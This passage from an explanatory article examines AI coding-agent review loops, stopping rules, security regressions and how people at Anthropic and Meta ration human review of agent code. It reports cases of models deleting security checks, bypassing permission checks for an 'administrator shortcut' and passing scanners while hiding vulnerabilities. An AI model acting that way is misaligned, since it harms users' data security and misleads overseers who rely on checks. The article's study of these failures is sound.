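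The late peaks may have occurred because each session noticed only some of the existing defects, or because earlier corrections introduced new ones. The published counts don't separate the two, so we can't tell whether more cycles were making the code better or whether some of the 116 corrections were wasted on repairing the agent's own damage.

Abenhaïm stopped after two cycles in a row with no findings. This is stronger evidence than one clean cycle, but if the model can't detect a certain kind of defect, running more cycles won't reveal it.

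The finished feature worked the first time anyone ran it, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions. But this is a single case with no comparison. The developer who reported it built both the application and the agent, and nobody else checked whether all 116 corrections were necessary.

### Repairs that stop working

Most programming tasks are much smaller, and on these the benefit of repeated repair fades quickly. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models up to five chances to repair each failed HumanEval solution. They described the effectiveness of successive attempts with an exponential curve:

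```
effectiveness at attempt t = initial effectiveness × e^(−λt)
```

Effectiveness halves every 0.69/λ attempts, so a larger λ means a faster decline. For Phi-4, with a λ of 0.77, it halves about every 0.9 attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

Part of this decline comes from the sorting effect in the retry model, since the programs that are easiest to repair leave first. But the models also seem to get stuck on a failing approach. Adnan and Kuhn tried clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model only the original problem. With six attempts in total either way, this raised the share of problems solved from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

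All nine models listed improved with a fresh start at one or both of the two moments tested. Two did worse with the earlier one, by about one problem each. These are small, old models. The strongest of the 18, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved everything within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure.

### Security faults from repeated revision

Tests often don't cover security, so repeated revision can make code less secure without any test failing. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten pieces of code in which scanning tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under four kinds of instruction, with no tests or human review between rounds. Each piece averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had increased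 by 37.6%.

In one case, the model was told to make a memory function faster, and in the first round it removed the check that kept the program within its allotted memory. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for better security led to 38. However, the experiment's design makes harm almost inevitable, because if the starting code has no faults, changes can only leave its security the same or make it worse.

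*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repairs to server and network configuration code that did need fixing. Repairs caused security checks to fail at a rate of 22.8% in the first round, 29.5% in the third and 20.8% in the fifth, which is direct evidence against a constant r. Later repairs reversed 36.6% of these regressions, usually in the next round.

One safeguard is to scan the code after each round and reject any version with new vulnerabilities. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, tested this with GPT-5-Nano over ten rounds. The scanner's count of serious vulnerabilities never rose, but Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code and found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of the scanned sequences, compared with 12.5% of those with no protection. These problems included deleted input checks, which leave no pattern for a scanner to recognize. In another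 example, the model responded to a request to "add an administrator shortcut" by creating a path around the permission checks.

Scanning does not appear to have reduced the hidden problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to make larger changes, but this is doubtful because a version with both scanning and tests scored 12.5%, the same as no protection.

Their own system reduced the figure to 2.1%. It lists the parts of the code that protect security, such as permission checks, and rejects any revision that removes one. It also limits the size of each change and returns to the last accepted version when retries run out. With these protections, the system rejected 39% of proposed revisions and completed only 77% of the requested tasks. The evidence comes from 24 small programs and relies on one model's judgment of what counts as a hidden problem.

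### When to stop

A loop needs a round limit because its benefits shrink while its costs and risks continue. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that, across several tools and models, most of the achievable gains came within three or four repair steps. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system for editing code on request, stops after three for similar reasons. Three rounds is a sensible default for an ordinary change, but it would have ended the 17-cycle audit far too early. A team can set its own limit by running the loop on past tasks with known answers, counting fixes and regressions in each round, and stopping at the round where regressions match fixes.

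Within the limit, the loop should continue only if the latest review produced a new, confirmed finding, such as a failing test or a specific line that breaks a requirement. A vague request to improve the code can lead to the unnecessary changes seen in the security experiments. For a large or risky change, a second clean review is worthwhile, preferably by a different reviewer.

Passing tests alone is a less reliable signal for when to stop. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined what would happen if a harness stopped agents once the project's tests had passed twice. With the SWE-agent harness, this would have lowered the share of solved tasks by 2.8 points, because later changes repaired more than they broke. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it would have raised the share by 0.9 points, because later changes did more harm than good. With three other models, the tests rarely passed, so the rule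 would hardly ever have applied.

If the same check keeps failing after repairs, the next attempt should start from the original request in a fresh context. If that fails too, a person should look at the task, because the request may be unclear or the check may be wrong.

The budget has to cover repairs as well as reviews. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, the critic confirmed a real fault, but the worker reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair. Stopping early on easy tasks can free up budget for repairs. In simulations by Iyengar, stopping at the first accepted solution saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of success.

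A person should also see work that the reviewer accepted only after several rejections. The retry model suggests that such work is more likely to be wrong, even though its final review is clean. For the CSV export, the rules might look like this:

```
after each round:
    run every test, then the reviewer
    if this version passes every check the saved one passed:
        save this version
    if all tests pass and no confirmed finding is open:
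        if the reviewer rejected two earlier versions:
            ask a person
        otherwise accept this version
    else if this was round 3, or the budget can't cover another round:
        give a person the saved version and the open findings
    else if the same check has failed twice in a row:
        start the next round from the original request
    else:
        send the worker the confirmed findings
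```

Suppose the second round adds the missing permission check but breaks the handling of commas in company names. The harness doesn't save that version, because the previous one passed the comma test. Instead, it sends the worker the failing test. If the third round fixes the comma handling and keeps the permission check, the harness saves that version. If the reviewer rejected both earlier versions, a person decides whether to accept the third.

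## When a person reviews the work

A review loop may pass a change to a person because it has run out of rounds or because the change touches something sensitive. The person is expected to settle what the tests and models could not. Often the person knows more. The owner of the business application knows whether the CSV export should follow the filter on the customer page, and may also know of a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a contract that forbids exporting one large customer's contact details.

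A person can also take responsibility. If the customer list leaks, customers will want someone to answer for the decision to release the export. Teams don't agree on who that is. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, asked engineers and managers who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a program merges it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

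*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes two purposes of review, finding problems before release and building a shared understanding of the codebase. A model can do much of the first, but the team learns nothing from its comments to another model unless a person reads them.

### The stages of supervising an agent

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers compared these with an older framework by Sheridan, written for supervisors of machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, and arrived at seven stages:

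| Stage | What the developer does | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Review, or Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | Review |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries the feature | The next task, Teach or Manual Fix |
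| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code directly | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in instruction files or documentation | The next Plan |

In Sheridan's framework, the supervisor plans the work and then teaches the machine by translating the plan into commands. A coding agent can act on the plan directly, so teaching now mostly comes after review. A plan always leaves something out, the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the developer sees the guesses only in the finished work. One participant reviewed to find "the gap between my intent and the result". Another often realized during review that the original instructions had omitted something, and then sent the agent the missing information.

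Developers fixed the code by hand when the change was small or when they expected more prompting to take longer. In the CSV export example, if the owner filters the list, clicks Export and gets every customer, they would probably explain the missing requirement to the agent. If they find a misspelled button label, they might just correct it themselves. The code should be reviewed again after either correction, since a person's edit can break something too.

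Park and colleagues then used the stages to analyze 102 Reddit threads about supervising agents. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 of the 1,114 relevant passages concerned review and only 40 concerned fixing code by hand. These counts don't measure how developers spend their time. Some commenters had found ways to make later reviews shorter. One, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check that runs before each commit.

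The framework describes what developers do and doesn't measure which habits produce better software. The participants may have divided their work into stages partly because the researchers showed them Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams.

### More code than people can read

Agents have increased the amount of code much faster than companies have added reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among merged changes submitted by people, significant lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

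Anthropic reported similar growth in March 2026, with code output per engineer up 200% in a year. Its customers said reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

The LeadDev survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer, so it benefits if managers believe people can't keep up with code review. In the survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. Review cycles had slowed since AI tools were adopted, according to 38% of respondents, while 25% said they had sped up.

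About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure includes guidance during the work, so it doesn't measure how many finished changes someone read closely.

### Approving code without fully understanding it

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But these reviews are often shallow. Kerner reports that 58% understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and that 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

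The harness has already checked that the CSV export runs and passes its tests. If a person approves it for those reasons, the approval records who accepted the code but adds no evidence about it.

People may also rely too much on a model reviewer. In the survey, 74% said that a human always or usually checks what an AI review tool flags. These checks can catch false alarms but not faults that the tool missed.

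Good automated checks can make close reading harder to sustain. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the model reviewer passed 830, of which 20 were faulty. A person who reads all 830 will find about 41 sound changes for every faulty one. After approving dozens of sound changes in a row, the person can easily start to assume that the next one is sound too.

The survey measured people's confidence, not how many faults they found. Faults do get past people; the defects in Patel and colleagues' benchmark, for example, all entered real open-source projects. But a collection of missed defects can't show what share of all defects reviewers miss, or whether they miss more in code written by agents. A team could measure its own miss rate by planting known faults in a sample of changes, with the reviewers' general consent, and counting how many they catch before the merge.

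### Ways to ration attention

If people can't read everything closely, they have to choose. *Queue & AI* models this choice as a trade-off between the cost of a reviewer's time and the cost of an error that escapes. A simplified version of the rule is to read a change if:

```
chance of a fault × chance that review catches it × cost if it escapes
    > cost of the reviewer's time
```

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults, an escaped fault costs $5,000, and reading a change costs $40. Reading is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1%. If an escaped fault would expose the whole customer list and cost $500,000, that threshold falls to 0.01%.

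*Queue & AI* (2026) points out that a reviewer's time costs more when there is a backlog, because time spent on one change delays all the others. If a backlog raises the effective cost from $40 to $120, the first threshold rises from 1% to 3%. Reviewers therefore check a smaller share of the work when there is more of it, even if the work is no safer.

Companies use several signals to decide what a person must read:

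| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Location of the change | A policy file requires a person's approval for changes to billing code |
| Estimated risk | A model or statistical score sends the riskier changes to people |
| Track record of the source | A type of automated change loses its exemption after causing an incident |
| Time of review | A low-risk change goes live first and a person reads it later |

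Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* bases review requirements mainly on where the changed files are in the repository. A rules file in the repository can set how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve them. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. The program reads the rules from the main branch, so a pull request can't relax its own requirements by editing the file.

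CodeRabbit considers its engineers' track records when deciding whose changes need human review. Harjot Gill, its chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, people review that engineer's changes until the record improves.

Any of these rules can send the wrong changes to people. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and someone has to know that before a program can pick out those changes.

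### The Claude Code team's process

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. In their October 2026 account, Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it is a better way to judge its safety than asking whether a human read the code. The team wants most pull requests to need at most one person, who may be the author, without more reverted changes or incidents.

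A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and build, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. On the pull request, the required automated checks run again on several platforms. Agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. A failed check or an open finding blocks the merge.
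3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve.
4. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the code and repeats the checks.
5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the release is gradual. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the feature or undo the change.

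Some code always needs a person's review, whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, lists billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that configure the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. After one pull request went through more than 50 review rounds overnight, the team had the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change.

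From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have risen. If the number of merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests than before.

The revert rate also leaves out faults nobody has noticed and faults the team fixed with a new change or by switching off a feature. The models and the automated checks may have improved over the same months. The figures give no sign that the process made the code worse, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk tiers.

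Another concern is that every reviewer except the humans is Claude. If Claude's reviewers share a blind spot, a change that needs no human approval gets no independent review. paddo examined 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The count is rough because twelve of the 29 came from one pull request, some of the bugs may have appeared between the two reviews, and Claude itself decided which findings were real.

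### Meta's RADAR

Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which changes can go into the codebase without a person reading them first. Adams and colleagues report that it has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed about 25,000 a day.

For a change written by an AI tool, RADAR works as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial reporting law, and changes that require additional reviews. The tool must also have approval to use RADAR.
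2. A statistical model called the Diff Risk Score predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Tools with a good safety record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and others only if it is among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It accepts the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
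4. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then RADAR merges it.

One of Meta's tools works from stored prompts, each for a particular kind of change. Changes made from a prompt are eligible for RADAR only if that prompt's changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. The rules for code written by people are stricter, and by default only the safest 5% of changes qualify. Whoever wrote such a change can merge it at once and have a person review it later, and some changes need no human review. Each part of the company can set its own thresholds.

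People reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't mean it is fifty times better than a human reviewer.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents:

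| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Other 90% | 90,000 | 40 | 0.04% |

The second group's rate is 13.5 times lower, even if the same people reviewed both groups with equal care. RADAR's usual limits admit much less than the safest 90%, and its other rules exclude additional risky code. Selecting safer code could therefore account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

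The way Meta calculated the rates may widen the gap further. Meta divided the number of reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. Any of those that never entered the codebase could not have caused an incident.

A footnote may provide better evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand. The wording is ambiguous, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, they made this judgment in hindsight, and minor faults may never have become incidents.

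Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The paper concludes that this did not reduce safety, but it gives revert and incident rates only for the whole rollout. To support that conclusion, it would need to compare the rates before and after Meta relaxed the threshold.

The gain in speed is clearer. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. The paper also reports that the median time from submission to completion fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

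### Screening work before a person sees it

RADAR replaces the human reviewer on some changes. A team that wants a person to approve everything can still have an AI model screen the work first and send back what looks wrong. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when screening helps.

In one workflow, AI workers, model judges and human reviewers each have limited capacity. Finished work goes either to a judge or straight to a person. Work that either rejects goes back to the workers, and a task is complete only when a person accepts it. Screening by judges saves reviewers time by removing faulty work, but every false rejection makes a worker redo correct work.

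The parameters of one of their examples, with an hour as the unit of time, are as follows. The workers can make 100 attempts an hour, of which 70% are right. The judges can screen 90 attempts an hour, wrongly rejecting 10% of the right ones and wrongly accepting 20% of the faulty ones. Each person can review 10 an hour. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

| Human reviewers | Tasks completed per hour, no screening | With as much screening as possible | Best share to screen | With the best share |
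|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 100% | 45.7 |
| 7 | 49.0 | 62.2 | 92% | 62.2 |
| 8 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 65% | 65.5 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 0% | 70.0 |

With five people, human time is the bottleneck. Screening raises the share of correct answers in the work they review from 70% to 91%, so they spend less time on faulty work. With seven people, the judges reach their limit, and some work goes directly to people.

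With eight, the workers become the bottleneck. Each false rejection now takes time a worker could have spent on a new task, so it's best to screen less even though the judges have spare capacity. With ten, people can review everything the workers produce, and screening only causes unnecessary rework.

The best use of a judge can also depend on the type of task. In another example, a strict judge for one type rejects 15% of right answers and accepts 10% of faulty ones. A lenient judge for the other type rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 40% of faulty ones. If 30% of attempts are faulty, 95% of the work accepted by the strict judge is right, compared with 85% for the lenient one. But 28% of the strict judge's rejections are mistakes, compared with 16% of the lenient judge's. When people are scarce, the team should therefore start by screening the type of task that has the strict judge.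 When workers are scarce, it should give priority to the type that has the lenient judge.

People are usually the scarce resource when working with coding agents, because a team can start another agent in seconds. If workers are plentiful, the best policy in Lin and Zhang's model is to screen as much as the judges can handle, provided they accept right answers more often than faulty ones. This supports the common practice of having an AI reviewer check work before a person does. But rework by agents costs money, which Lin and Zhang don't subtract when they maximize the number of completed tasks.

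They also assume that people never make mistakes. A reviewer who skims will pass some faulty work, and screening has the further benefit of catching some of those faults first. But a reviewer who knows that an AI has already checked the work may read it less carefully. The model includes neither effect, so its results apply to the amount of work that gets through, not the number of faults.

### Reading every change or only a few

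The first reason to have a person read every change is that a risk classifier can miss dangerous changes that look routine. The original CSV export looked routine but lacked a permission check, and a classifier that overlooked this could have let it through without human review. A model reviewer might make the same mistake, so adding more automated layers doesn't necessarily help.

People who stop reading code may also lose the ability to judge the changes they do read. Some developers in the threads that Park and colleagues studied read agents' code mainly to keep a working picture of the system in their heads, and one periodically rewrote a risky function by hand for this reason. The Claude Code team, by contrast, claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was already true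 of many large programs before AI, but a team in which each part of the code has someone who understands it is different from one in which some parts have nobody. The harm from losing that understanding could take years to appear, and a revert rate measured over four months wouldn't show it.

The case for reading few changes is that a rule to read everything doesn't produce close reading of everything. People respond to an impossible workload by skimming, and a skimmed approval is worse than none if others rely on it. Time is better spent on the changes most likely to do harm. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to review each of the 830 changes that passed the model reviewer, and catches every fault. Suppose also that a risk score places 60% of the 20 faults in the riskiest 10% of the changes:

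| Changes read | Hours | Faults found | Hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 83 | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Other 747 | 125 | 8 | 15.6 |

A fault in the second group takes more than 13 times as long to find. For most faults in an ordinary application, 15 hours of an engineer's time would cost more than repairing the damage later, especially if the team can undo a change in minutes. The engineer could spend those hours writing better tests or reading the riskiest 83 more closely.

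Whether a person should review changes that look safe depends on how many faults remain in them, how many of those faults a person would catch, and how much damage they would do before someone noticed. Anthropic's and Meta's published rates don't settle this, because Anthropic compared different months and Meta compared different kinds of changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were not randomly assigned.

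In a better experiment, the team would randomly choose half of the changes that the system rates as safe for a careful human review, and merge the rest without one. After several months, it would compare the reverts, incidents and later repairs in the two groups. It could also ask the engineers to explain parts of the code, to see whether those who read less of it understood it less. A company that can't run a full experiment could have people closely read a random 2% of the exempt changes, to check whether the risk score was missing problems.

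The answer may also differ between parts of the same application. If the export puts its columns in the wrong order, the team can fix it the same day without losing anything. If the export gives the customer list to ordinary users, undoing the change won't get the list back. A policy file could therefore let most changes to the customer page through on automated checks alone, but require review by someone who knows the permission rules for any change to the code that sends customer data out of the system.
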